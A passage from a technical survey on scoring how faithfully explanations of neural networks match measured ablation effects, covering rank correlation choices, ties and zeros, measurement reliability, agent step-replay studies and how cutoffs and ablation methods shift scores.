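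Two of the paper's checks seem to be evidence against this. In the first, the share of active features explains only 2% of the variation in the gap across sentences for the linear probe, and 8% for the other. But if most sentences have a similar share of inactive features, that share can produce a large average gap while explaining little of the variation around it. In the second, after controlling for how strongly each feature is active, local scores still have a partial correlation with effects of 0.18 for the linear probe and 0.15 for the other, so they do seem to carry some information beyond activity.

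Zeros do not fully explain the advantage of local scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, with the signs kept, removing the inactive features increased this advantage from 0.29 to 0.46 for the linear probe.

SHAP compares a feature's activation with its average, so an inactive feature usually gets a nonzero score for being absent. Ablation cannot test whether that absence mattered, because there is nothing to remove. The resulting structural zero therefore does not show that the absence was unimportant.

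### Choosing a coefficient

The many versions of Kendall's tau differ mainly in how they treat tied pairs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares them on a task with the same structure as a per-example faithfulness score. An automatic metric and experts each grade about fifteen machine translations of one sentence, and the analyst correlates the grades. In the English–German data, 53% of the pairs tie on the experts' grades, mostly because both translations are free of errors. One metric, MaTESe, ranked second of eighteen under tau-b and sixteenth under a version that counts each of a metric's ties as a mistake. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score under that version from −0.46 to about 0.15.

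Spearman's rho gives tied values their average rank. Many published scores use it, so it suits comparisons with them, provided both studies treat joint zeros the same way.

Tau-b leaves out pairs that tie on both lists. A pair that ties on only one list still counts in one of the denominator's two factors, which pulls the score toward zero. This is a reasonable default for small cause sets because it penalizes an explanation both for missing a difference and for showing one that isn't there.

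Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops every tied pair:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

For the six components, gamma is 7/9 = 0.78. It excludes the three pairs in which the explanation fails to separate component 2 from components 4, 5 and 6. An explanation that named only component 1 would get a perfect gamma of 1. Gamma is suitable when ties in the claims don't reflect the explanation's quality, for instance because its format allows only "high" or "low". Reports of gamma should include the number of pairs that remain.

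Somers' D treats the two lists differently. In the version most useful here, the denominator is the number of pairs whose effects differ:

D = (C − D′) / (pairs with different effects)

where D′ is the number of discordant pairs. The six components get 7/12 = 0.58. A tie in the claims counts against the explanation, while a tie in the effects doesn't count at all. This suits effects with many unresolved zeros, since the true order of those causes is unknown. The drawback is that D cannot detect invented differences. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, the experts' grades are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the metric's are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Gamma and Somers' D are both 1, even though the metric separates four translations that the experts consider equal. Tau-b is 0.77.

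A further family of coefficients comes from fields such as health care and ecology, where many measurements are zero. Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data*, build on a formula by Pimentel and colleagues that separates the zeros from the rest:

tau = p₁₁² · t + 2(p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀) + 2p₁₁ · [ p₁₀(1 − 2q₁) + p₀₁(1 − 2q₂) ]

Here p₁₁ is the share of causes with a positive claim and a positive effect, p₁₀ the share with only a positive claim, p₀₁ the share with only a positive effect, and p₀₀ the share where both are zero. The term t is Kendall's tau within the p₁₁ group. The term q₁ is the probability that a claim from the p₁₀ group exceeds one from the p₁₁ group, and q₂ is the probability that an effect from the p₀₁ group exceeds one from the p₁₁ group.

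In the running example, p₁₁ = 1/3, p₀₀ = 1/2, p₀₁ = 1/6 and p₁₀ = 0. Components 1 and 3 are in the right order, so t = 1. Component 2's effect lies between theirs, so q₂ = 1/2 and the last term is zero. The result is 1/9 + 1/3 = 0.44. The ceiling is 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56, where 2/3 is the larger share of zeros.

Perrone and colleagues add a correction for ties among the positive values. They left tau-b out of their results because it did so poorly in their simulations. *Novel Tau-Informed Initialization for Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Copulas with Discrete Margins* (2025) repeats this verdict in stronger terms. But Perrone and colleagues judged each coefficient by its distance from a tau that counts all pairs, tied or not. Tau-b divides by fewer pairs, so it estimates a different and usually larger number. It is a bad estimate of their target, but that is no reason to avoid it as a faithfulness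 score. The zero-inflated versions could be useful for pooled data with hundreds of causes, but the smallest simulated sample has 150 observations, and there is no evidence that they work for twenty.

The next table shows how each coefficient responds to joint zeros in the running example.

| Coefficient | Treatment of ties | No joint zeros | Three | Twenty-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | None needed | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
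| Spearman's rho | Midranks | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | Ties on one list lower the score | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gamma | Drops all tied pairs | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Somers' D | Only ties in the claims lower the score | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Zero-inflated tau | Models zeros separately | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Gamma ignores ties but still changes the most of all the versions of tau, because each joint zero also forms concordant pairs with components 1 and 3. The zero-inflated tau falls because its maximum possible value falls, to 0.15 with twenty-three joint zeros. Changing the coefficient therefore doesn't solve the problem of joint zeros. The analyst has to decide which causes belong in the set, preferably before seeing the effects, and remove structural joint zeros.

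### Small values that do not tie

Many methods never produce an exact zero. They give unimportant causes tiny values, and a rank correlation then ranks those values as if their differences were meaningful.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers with an attention mechanism, which gives every word a positive weight. They used Kendall's tau to compare these weights with the change in output from deleting each word. In their recurrent networks, tau averaged about 0.33 for sentences from film reviews and 0.30 for full reviews. They concluded that attention weights are not a reliable explanation, but acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise to tau and lower it.

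They gave two reasons for doubting that noise explains the result. First, noise should also have lowered the agreement between the deletion effects and a third measure, based on gradients, yet those two agreed better with each other on almost every dataset, by more than 0.2 on average. Second, in a simpler network without recurrence, attention's agreement with the deletion effects was about 0.375 higher.

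These are good arguments against noise in the deletion effects, but weaker ones against noise in the attention weights. Noise in the weights could scramble the order of the unimportant words in the recurrent network without affecting the other comparison. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures only on the top few words.

A calculation shows where this is plausible. Suppose attention puts the k most important of n words in perfect order, above all the others, and the rest in random order. The expected tau is

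1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The film-review sentences average 19 words. With k = 3, the expected tau is 0.30, close to what Jain and Wallace measured, so tau alone can't show whether their result comes from a good explanation of the three words that matter or a mediocre explanation of all the words. The full reviews average 179 words, so k = 3 gives an expected tau of only 0.03, and a tau of 0.30 would require about 29 words in perfect order. The agreement measured on the full reviews therefore extends well beyond a handful of top words.

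*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* suggests that the same kind of noise may explain why its correlations drop when every token is included, but that comparison uses only ten responses per model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open language models can explain closed ones, finds that squared Pearson correlations between attributions are more stable than Spearman's rho when many attributions are near zero. This is expected because tiny values barely affect Pearson's r, but it also means that r provides little information about them. If the analyst knows the resolution of the measurement, they can round the effects to it before ranking, which turns meaningless differences into ties that the coefficients above can handle.

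### Undefined scores

In small cause sets, one of the two lists is often constant, which leaves the correlation undefined. Removing causes that are zero in both lists makes this more common, because the correlation is always undefined when one cause remains and can only be 1, −1 or undefined when two remain.

Statistical software usually returns the same "not a number" for three kinds of undefined score, which have different meanings. If the claims are constant and the effects vary, the explanation fails to separate causes that differ. If the effects are constant and the claims vary, either the explanation describes differences that don't exist or the measurement failed to detect real ones. If both are constant, there was no order to get right or wrong.

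Most analysts drop examples with undefined correlations from the average, often without noticing, and this favors vague explanations. Deutsch and colleagues found this problem in a public competition between translation metrics. MaTESe's mean tau-b was 0.281 and Metric-X's was 0.270, but MaTESe produced so many ties that its average covered only 773 source sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296, ahead of MaTESe. The researchers also rounded Metric-X's grades into a few equal-width groups. The average rose by a large margin because correlations became undefined for the hard sentences, whose translations had similar grades, and those sentences dropped out.

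Setting undefined scores to zero closes this loophole, but it gives a zero to an explanation that correctly assigns equal importance to causes with equal effects. It also raises the average of an explanation whose other scores are negative.

Suppose explanations A and B both average 0.6 on six prompts. On four others, B scores 0.2, while A gives every cause the same importance, so its score is undefined. If the analyst drops undefined scores, A has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.44. If the analyst counts them as zeros, B does, 0.44 to 0.36. If the analyst compares only the six prompts where both have a score, the two are equal.

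It is better to report the mean over defined scores together with the number of undefined ones and which list was constant in each. Comparisons between explanations should use only the examples on which all of them have a score, with the undefined counts alongside. These shared examples may be easier than the rest, which would still bias the comparison, and the counts show how serious this could be. Wan and Han (2026) follow most of this advice in *Strength Is Not Value*, a study of error detection in databases. They state that they exclude undefined Spearman correlations instead of setting them to zero, and report that none occurred in their 1,155 runs.

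Floating-point errors can hide undefined scores. If six equal effects are stored with differences in the sixteenth decimal place, the software will rank them and return an ordinary-looking correlation. Rounding the effects to the resolution of the measurement before ranking them prevents this too.

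## Checking whether the measured effects repeat

A faithfulness correlation is computed by comparing an explanation with the measured effects as if they were exact. The effects are usually estimates from a limited number of prompts or sampled answers, and measuring them again would give somewhat different numbers. This noise lowers the score of even a perfect explanation, so a low score may be due to the measurement instead of the explanation.

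### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each measured effect is the true effect plus an independent random error. The reliability of the effects, R, is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between causes:

R = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

With many causes, the correlation that the analyst sees is approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

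Statisticians call this loss attenuation. The true effects of the six components have a variance of 0.204 / 6 = 0.034. If each component's effect again varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher uses a single prompt, the errors have a variance of 0.01, so R = 0.034 / 0.044 = 0.77. The explanation's r of 0.85 then shrinks to 0.85 × √0.77 = 0.75. An explanation that gave every component its true effect would score 0.88 instead of 1.

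Reliability depends on the set of causes as well as on the measurement. The full set looks reliable mostly because component 1 has a much larger effect than the others. Without component 1, the true effects have a variance of only 0.006, and the same errors give an R of 0.38.

### Measuring everything twice

An analyst can estimate R by measuring every effect twice, with the same causes and intervention but different prompts or random seeds, and correlating the two sets of measurements. This works because the true effects are the same both times and the errors are independent. The correlation should cover the same causes as the explanation's score and use the same coefficient and treatment of zeros.

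Repeating the ablations with new seeds on the old prompts shows how precise the effects are on those prompts, but checking whether the effects hold elsewhere requires new prompts. If the model is deterministic, repeating an ablation on the same prompt returns the same number, so it provides no new evidence.

A study that already has repeated measurements can split them. The fifty answers that Matton and colleagues collected for each version of a question, for example, would make two sets of 25. Each set needs its own baseline answers, because an error in a shared baseline would enter both sets and could make them look too similar. The correlation between the halves is the reliability of half the data. With k times as much data, reliability rises to

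kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Halves that correlate at 0.60 imply a reliability of 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75 for the full data.

The explanation's score should be compared with √R, which is higher than R, because only one of the two lists being correlated contains measurement error. If R is 0.25, a perfect explanation would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.45 is close to the best the data could show. If R is 0.95, a score of 0.45 is poor. The square root formula applies to Pearson's r, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

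Here is an invented second measurement of the six components:

| Component | Claimed importance | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No effect changed by more than 0.03 between the two measurements. Pearson's r between them is 0.99, and the explanation's r falls from 0.85 to 0.80. But Spearman's rho between the measurements is only 0.65, and the explanation's rho falls from 0.72 to 0.26, mainly because component 3 dropped from third place to a tie for last.

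When effects are close to zero, their order is mostly noise, because the gaps between them are smaller than the errors. If the measured effects of components 4, 5 and 6 scatter around zero, component 3 would fall below at least one of them nearly one time in five, even with a hundred prompts. The order among components 4, 5 and 6 would be random however many prompts the researcher used.

The disagreement between the two measurements also shows how coarsely to round the effects before ranking them. If we round to the nearest 0.1, both lists become 0.5, 0.2 and four zeros, and the explanation's rho is 0.50 for both.

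### 172 agent steps

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, ran this kind of check on an AI agent. The agent is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model that does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home. Each run succeeds or fails as a whole, and some training methods are meant to estimate how much credit each step deserves.

To measure a step's effect, Zhang restores the run to the moment before that step. The agent then either repeats its original action or takes one of four alternatives, and continues to the end. The effect is

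success rate after the original action − mean success rate after the four alternatives

The study covers 172 steps, with four spread across each of 43 runs. For each of the five actions at a step, it generated 16 continuations in a first set, bank A, and 16 more with different random seeds in a second set, bank B. The resulting 27,520 continuations took about 28 hours to generate on an A100 GPU.

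Zhang compared bank B with all of bank A and with smaller parts of it:

| Continuations per action in bank A | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With all 16 continuations, resampling whole runs gives 95% intervals of 0.554 to 0.835 for r, 0.134 to 0.517 for rho, and 0.096 to 0.438 for tau-b, which is estimated at 0.269. The gap between r and rho is 0.406 (0.202 to 0.601), so it is unlikely to be due to which runs happened to be in the study. Zhang had set a rho of 0.5 in advance as the criterion for a stable ranking. The estimated rho is well below that, but its interval extends just past 0.5, so Zhang does not treat the failure to meet the criterion as definitive.

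An older set of measurements of the same steps, also with three continuations per action, has almost the same r with bank B as the three-continuation row above (0.439), but a rho of only 0.063. Rebuilding the software environment between the two sets may explain part of the difference. Even so, a rank correlation based on three continuations is fragile.

### Why Pearson improves and the ranks barely do

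The rise in r is roughly what averaging out noise would produce. If R is 0.736 with 16 continuations, the Spearman–Brown formula implies correlations with bank B of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.65 for one, three and eight continuations. The measured values are somewhat lower but rise in the same way.

Rho lags behind r, probably because r depends mainly on a few steps with large effects, and 16 continuations are enough to find those again. At most other steps, the agent nearly always fails whatever it does, so the order of their effects depends on a handful of successes. With three continuations per action, a single success gives an effect of +0.333 if it follows the original action and −0.083 if it follows an alternative.

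In one run in the older data, for example, the agent kept picking up the same cloth, and three of these identical actions had measured effects of +0.333, −0.167 and +0.250. The −0.167 came from no successes in three continuations of the original action and two successes in twelve continuations of the alternatives.

An effect is exactly zero only if the original action has the average number of successes for the five actions, which requires the total number of successes to be a multiple of five. The older data covers 1,768 steps with 15 continuations each. In 1,204 steps, all 15 continuations ended the same way, so the effect had to be zero. In another 509, the total was not a multiple of five, so the effect could not be zero. Only the remaining 55 steps could have gone either way. Zhang found 540 nonzero effects, but assigning the successes to actions at random would produce about 537, so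 Zhang does not use this count to estimate how many steps mattered.

Using more continuations reduces the errors in the measured effects, but it also breaks ties. Of the 172 steps, 105 had an effect of exactly zero in the older data. With 16 continuations, 31 of those 105 had nonzero estimates, though none was distinguishable from zero. Each new nonzero estimate moves its step past all the steps still tied at zero in the ranking.

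Suppose three components have clearly different effects and thirteen have none, so the measurements for those thirteen scatter around zero. As the amount of data grows, r between two banks approaches 1, but the average rho approaches only 0.46 and the average tau 0.35. The rank correlations stay low because 78 of the 120 pairs consist of two components without an effect, and the two banks put those pairs in the same order only by chance.

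The steps in the ALFWorld runs may have small true differences in effect, which would allow a stable ranking with enough continuations. Zhang does not claim that the ranking would stay unstable however many were run, but the number needed could be very large. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time after any action, two steps whose effects differ by 0.02 would need about 1,200 continuations per action before that gap was twice its standard error.

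In bank B, only 3 of the 172 effects have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and in bank A only one does. The median interval in bank B is 0.589 wide. These intervals are conservative because they allow all five success rates to be wrong in the least favorable direction at once, so a method that produces narrower intervals might find more effects that differ from zero.

### Agreement within a run

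A credit score has to rank the steps within a run, but the pooled rho also compares steps from different runs. Each run has four steps, which make six pairs, so the 43 runs have 258 within-run pairs. The two banks agree on the order of 103 pairs and disagree on 47. The other 108 are tied in at least one bank, 77 of them in both. The banks agree on 69% of the 150 untied pairs (interval 60% to 77%), compared with 50% expected by chance.

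The median rho within a run is 0.600 (0.316 to 0.800), well above the pooled 0.330. Zhang therefore cautions against concluding that replay cannot rank steps at all. But the median covers only 29 runs, because in the other 14 at least one bank gives all four steps the same effect, which leaves rho undefined. Those 14 runs account for 84 of the 108 tied pairs.

The difference between rho values of 0.600 and 0.330 also exaggerates how much better the agreement is within runs. With four steps, a rho of 0.6 can mean that only four of the six pairs are in the same order. Tau-b over all the within-run pairs is (103 − 47) / √(165 · 166) = 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the pooled data.

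### A judge at its ceiling

Zhang also compared two credit scores with bank B. One comes from a judge, a larger Qwen model that reads the whole run and scores each step −1, 0 or 1. Its median rho within a run is 0.775, the highest possible for a score that singles out one of four causes with different effects. So in the median run, the judge singled out a step that ranked first or last in bank B.

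The median is based on only 13 of the 43 runs. In the other 30 runs, the judge's scores or the measured effects were constant in at least one of the comparisons that Zhang required. The interval runs from 0 to 0.775, so the judge may usually find the decisive step, or it may do no better than chance.

In the older data, which includes many more steps per run, the same judge had a median of 0.114 over 32 runs, a relation that was weak but detectable with a permutation test. The 0.114 and 0.775 figures cover different runs and steps, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of more continuations. On the same 13 runs and the same steps, the change from three to 16 continuations was 0.000, with an interval of −0.516 to 0.707.

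The other credit score is based on the probability the agent's own model assigns to an action when given the outcome of the run. Its median was 0.200 (−0.316 to 0.600) on 23 runs. Comparing the two medians does not show which score is better, because they too come from different sets of runs.

### Correcting for noise

Dividing an observed correlation by √R should undo the attenuation. For the six components, 0.75 / 0.88 recovers the original 0.85. But the correction requires a good estimate of R, which a small set of causes rarely provides.

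Zhang tried the correction on the older data. Zhang corrected only for noise in the effects, reasoning that anyone who uses a credit score also gets its noise. In 15 of 37 runs, the estimated reliability was zero or negative, so the correction could not be calculated. In another run, it was so close to zero that the corrected correlation was around a million.

A simulation then tested whether the correction could recover a known correlation. With that correlation set to 0.30, the upper limit of the corrected interval fell below 0.30 in 18.7% of trials. Zhang had decided in advance to accept no more than 5%, and withdrew the correction. The result was not a clear failure, because ties had lowered the correlation in the simulated data to about 0.245, and the upper limit fell below the value present in each dataset in 5.0% of trials. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.12, so noise had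 removed about half of the correlation. Reporting the score and the repeat correlation side by side is safer than combining them into one corrected number.

### Systems with known effects

Two banks can agree and both be wrong, because an error in the method will affect both. A researcher can check for such errors by testing the method on a system whose true effects are known.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) checks whether measured effects repeat for a software tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. The tool makes the agent choose again at one step, lets it continue from there, and records how much less often runs fail. Shah tested it on small artificial systems with planted effects.

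In one system, the middle of three steps decides the outcome. Choosing again at the first step also changes the outcome, because the agent then repeats the middle step. The tool therefore picks the latest step whose effect has an interval excluding zero, and here it correctly picked the middle step.

In another system, the run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no influence. Shah's figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Rerunning from the earlier step repeats both and lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Repeating only the later step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although the two steps together account for only 0.91. Two large banks would reproduce both effects almost perfectly. An explanation that gave the steps equal importance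 would be justified by their equal roles, but it would lose points for not ranking the earlier one higher.

The tool's other method estimates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. The correct values are 0.455 for each of the two steps and zero for the third. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, with a sum of 0.909. Shah reruns each combination whenever the calculation needs it, because reusing stored results would make the estimates look far more certain than they are. These tests show that the calculation works on simple systems, but they cannot measure how noisy the effects will be for a real agent.

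With a real agent, a researcher can at least construct an effect that should be zero. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measure how well a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. As a control, they replace the action at a random step with itself. The agent then succeeds in 27.7% of continuations, which would look like a large effect if the baseline were the original failure. When the baseline is a separate set of continuations after the same action, the effect is −0.6 percentage points, close to the true value of zero. This result is a good reason to measure the baseline again, as Zhang also does, instead of using the original outcome.

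Canale and Soulis also screened their runs for stability. They restarted each run five times with the original action. They kept a failed run only if at most 20% of its restarts succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80% did. This left 103 of 143 runs. Such screening makes effects easier to reproduce, but the results apply only to runs with stable outcomes.

Even after screening, the average effect was much more repeatable than the individual effects. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, the success rate improved by an average of 37.1 points the first time and 33.5 the second. Between the two runs, the improvements on individual failures correlated at only 0.58 and differed by 21 points on average. The model chose the same step both times for only 74% of the failures, which accounts for some of the difference. Each success rate also came from just five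 continuations.

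## How cutoffs and intervention choices move the score

When two sets of measurements agree on the large effects but disagree on the tiny ones, an obvious remedy is to treat every effect below some cutoff as zero. This usually makes a rank correlation more repeatable, but it also changes the score. Other choices also affect which effects count as zero and which causes enter the correlation.

| Choice | What it decides |
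|---|---|
| Effect-size cutoff | Which small effects become zero, or which causes drop out |
| Top-k rule | How many causes stay in the set, however large or small their effects |
| Significance filter | Which effects are clearly different from zero, given the amount of data |
| Ablation method | What replaces the removed activity, and so whether removal changes anything |
| Output measure | Which changes in the output register, and in what units |
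| Prompts | Which causes are active, and how much each one matters |

### A higher cutoff can lower or raise the score

Suppose a researcher sets every effect below a cutoff to zero in the running example and leaves the claimed importances alone.

| Cutoff | Remaining effects | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
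| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | None | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

With a cutoff of 0.05, components 3 to 6 tie at zero and get a midrank of 2.5. The products of the rank deviations sum to 6.25, and the squared deviations sum to 12.5 on each list, so rho = 6.25 / 12.5 = 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.25, components 2 to 6 tie, and rho rises to 7.5 / √(12.5 · 7.5) = 0.77.

The first cutoff erases the effect of component 3, which the explanation correctly placed above components 4, 5 and 6. Three concordant pairs become ties, and the score falls. The second cutoff also erases the effect of component 2, which the explanation missed. This removes the only discordant pair, and the score rises. Raising the cutoff can therefore move the score in either direction. It tends to lower the score when the explanation got the erased effect right, and to raise it when the explanation got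 that effect wrong.

The score can change only when the cutoff passes one of the measured effects, so every cutoff between 0.02 and 0.20 gives the same result here. Six causes allow at most seven different results, including the undefined one, and an analyst can easily compute them all.

Dropping causes with small effects can give a different score from setting those effects to zero. If the researcher drops every component with an effect below 0.05, only components 1 and 2 remain. These two points lie on a rising line, so all three coefficients equal 1, whereas setting the small effects to zero gives a rho of 0.50. A paper that mentions only "a threshold of 0.05" could mean either method. In the formal scheme that Shanklin and colleagues use to compare faithfulness criteria, the model's responses must not influence which comparisons enter the score. Dropping causes by their measured effect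 breaks that condition, while setting effects to zero keeps every comparison.

A cutoff on the claims can hide errors too. If the researcher also sets claims below 0.5 to zero, and uses a cutoff of 0.25 for the effects, component 1 is the only nonzero entry in both lists. The score is again 1, although the explanation still misses component 2.

### Top-k rules

A top-k rule fixes the number of causes instead of the size of the effect. Keeping the two components with the highest claimed importance selects components 1 and 3, and all three coefficients equal 1. Component 2 is excluded because its claimed importance is zero. Selecting causes only by claimed importance therefore hides the omissions that a faithfulness score should detect. This concern applies to any study that selects features by attribution size, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's does.

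The best measurements of how k affects noise come from benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoders five times with different random seeds. One of the benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether an autoencoder separates related concepts. For example, it trains a probe to recognize each of four professions. It then finds the N features whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy, and removes them. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three. Although this score is not a correlation, N is a top-k cutoff.

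The table gives the mean score for two autoencoders, with the standard deviation across seeds as a percentage of that mean.

| Features removed (N) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 (20%) | 0.005 (19%) |
| 10 | 0.017 (18%) | 0.025 (39%) |
| 50 | 0.045 (5.7%) | 0.094 (23%) |
| 100 | 0.062 (4.3%) | 0.157 (14%) |
| 500 | 0.127 (2.9%) | 0.345 (2.8%) |

The standard deviation is a small percentage of the score at N = 500 because the score is larger there. On Llama, the standard deviation actually doubles, from 0.002 to 0.004. On Gemma, the relative noise rises and then falls. At N = 50, two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for Chanin to call the difference reliable, which is almost as large as the score of 0.094.

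Low noise does not make N = 500 the right choice. Chanin also followed four autoencoders through training. With N at 50 or more, all four scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse.

Another benchmark in the study measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when the researcher removes the N features most associated with it. Chanin tested it with 35 autoencoders on an artificial model with known features, and computed Spearman's rho between each autoencoder's benchmark score and how well it had recovered those features. Rho was 0.65 at N = 10, −0.15 at N = 100 and −0.64 at N = 500. These correlations are across autoencoders rather than causes. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the reversal, because the benchmark's noise on Gemma was low, at 4.4% for N = 10 and 6.2% for N = 500.

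### Significance filters

A significance filter keeps an effect if it is, say, more than two standard errors from zero, so the cutoff depends on how much data the researcher collected. If each component's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, the cutoff is 0.2/√m for m prompts. With 16 prompts, the cutoff is 0.05 and the explanation's rho is typically 0.50. With 100 prompts, the cutoff is 0.02, which equals the effect of component 3, so that component passes about half the time. With 10,000 prompts, the cutoff is 0.002 and rho is 0.72. Two studies that use the same filter but different numbers of prompts can therefore give the same explanation different scores.

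*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) filters more cautiously. It ranks all sixteen attention heads of a particle-physics classifier by the effect of ablating them and marks those significant at the two-sigma level without removing the rest, so readers can apply a different cutoff. If sigma means the spread across the five training runs (0.050 to 0.056), the cutoff is about 0.1, compared with a largest effect of 1.49.

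Any cutoff produces some errors when the measurements are noisy. With a single prompt per component and a cutoff of 0.05, each of the three components with no effect has a 31% chance of passing, and at least one of them passes about two times in three. Component 3, which does have an effect, passes only 38% of the time. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) addresses measurement noise in models that estimate heart function from ultrasound. Its ablation replaces part of the image with randomly drawn pixels, so each measured effect depends partly on the draw. The study therefore measures every case in two independent batches of three draws each and estimates reliability from how well the batches agree.

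### Ablation method, output measure and prompts

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had earlier found that ablation choices can change a faithfulness score drastically. They retested a well-known circuit, a part of a network that supposedly performs one task. Its task is to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed a letter to" with the right name, Ann. The circuit's discoverers had ablated everything else in GPT-2 and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

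Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they substituted average activity or activity from another prompt, and whether they ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Among seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed, no two had used the same method.

Miller and colleagues also tested tiny networks compiled from known programs. In one of these, a connection carries information that the network uses only to locate each token. Positions are the same for every input, so substituting the activity from another input has no effect. Setting the activity to zero destroys the position information, so the measured effect is no longer zero. Both measurements are correct. For the circuit in GPT-2, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at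 all, and mean ablation to study only how it selects the right name.

Shanklin and colleagues likewise separate choices about what to evaluate from errors in measuring a fixed target. The spread of scores across ablation methods comes from such choices rather than from measurement noise, so more prompts will not remove it.

The ablation method can also determine which claimed effects are zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effects of ablating features with the changes implied by a probe that reads the model's state at the last position of the prompt. Zero ablation had an effect above a cutoff in 548 cases, but 213 of these involved features that never fire at that position, so the probe implied no change. Mean ablation left no such cases, because replacing a feature's activity with its average shifts the probe's score even where the feature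 is inactive.

Mean ablation may also produce effects too similar to rank. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, found in pilot tests that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so it used zero ablation instead. It interprets large effects only as evidence that the model needs those heads when nothing replaces them. That limit is sensible, but choosing a method because it separates the groups makes clear differences more likely to appear.

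The largest effects may be less sensitive to the choice of intervention. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared the importance of 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on a test of factual recall. The first-layer MLP ranked first under all three methods tried (swapping in other activity, zero ablation and mean ablation). This stability mainly helps Pearson's r, since rho and tau-b also depend on the order of the other 23 groups.

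Scores for image explanations are also sensitive to the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues this for scores based on deleting or inserting pixels. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) tested three explanation methods on handwritten digits. One of them, LRP, ranked worst when they replaced pixels with random noise and best when they blurred them. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods could come first under some combination of ordinary settings. They measured the area under a curve of model outputs, though they note that correlation is the other common way to summarize the same data.

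One proposal is to rank the methods under every defensible setting and average the ranks, which makes it harder to manipulate the result by picking a setting. But if the settings measure different things, as zero and mean ablation do, the average rank doesn't measure any one of them.

The output measure matters most in combination with a cutoff. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and removing each component lowers the logit difference by the amounts in the running example. If the logit difference starts at zero, removing component 1 lowers the probability of the first word by 0.12, removing component 2 lowers it by just under 0.05, and removing component 3 lowers it by 0.005. A cutoff of 0.05 on the drop in probability then keeps only component 1, and rho is 0.77. If the logit difference starts at 4, the first word has a probability of 98%, and removing component 1 lowers it by only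 0.011, so no effect passes the cutoff and the score is undefined.

### Changing many settings at once

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change with the data and settings. The researchers computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt in two simple tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. When they used a faster approximation common in other studies, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

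They then drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Averages for single models and tasks ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, and the search found the same circuit in GPT-2 small every time on a test of matching verbs to nouns.

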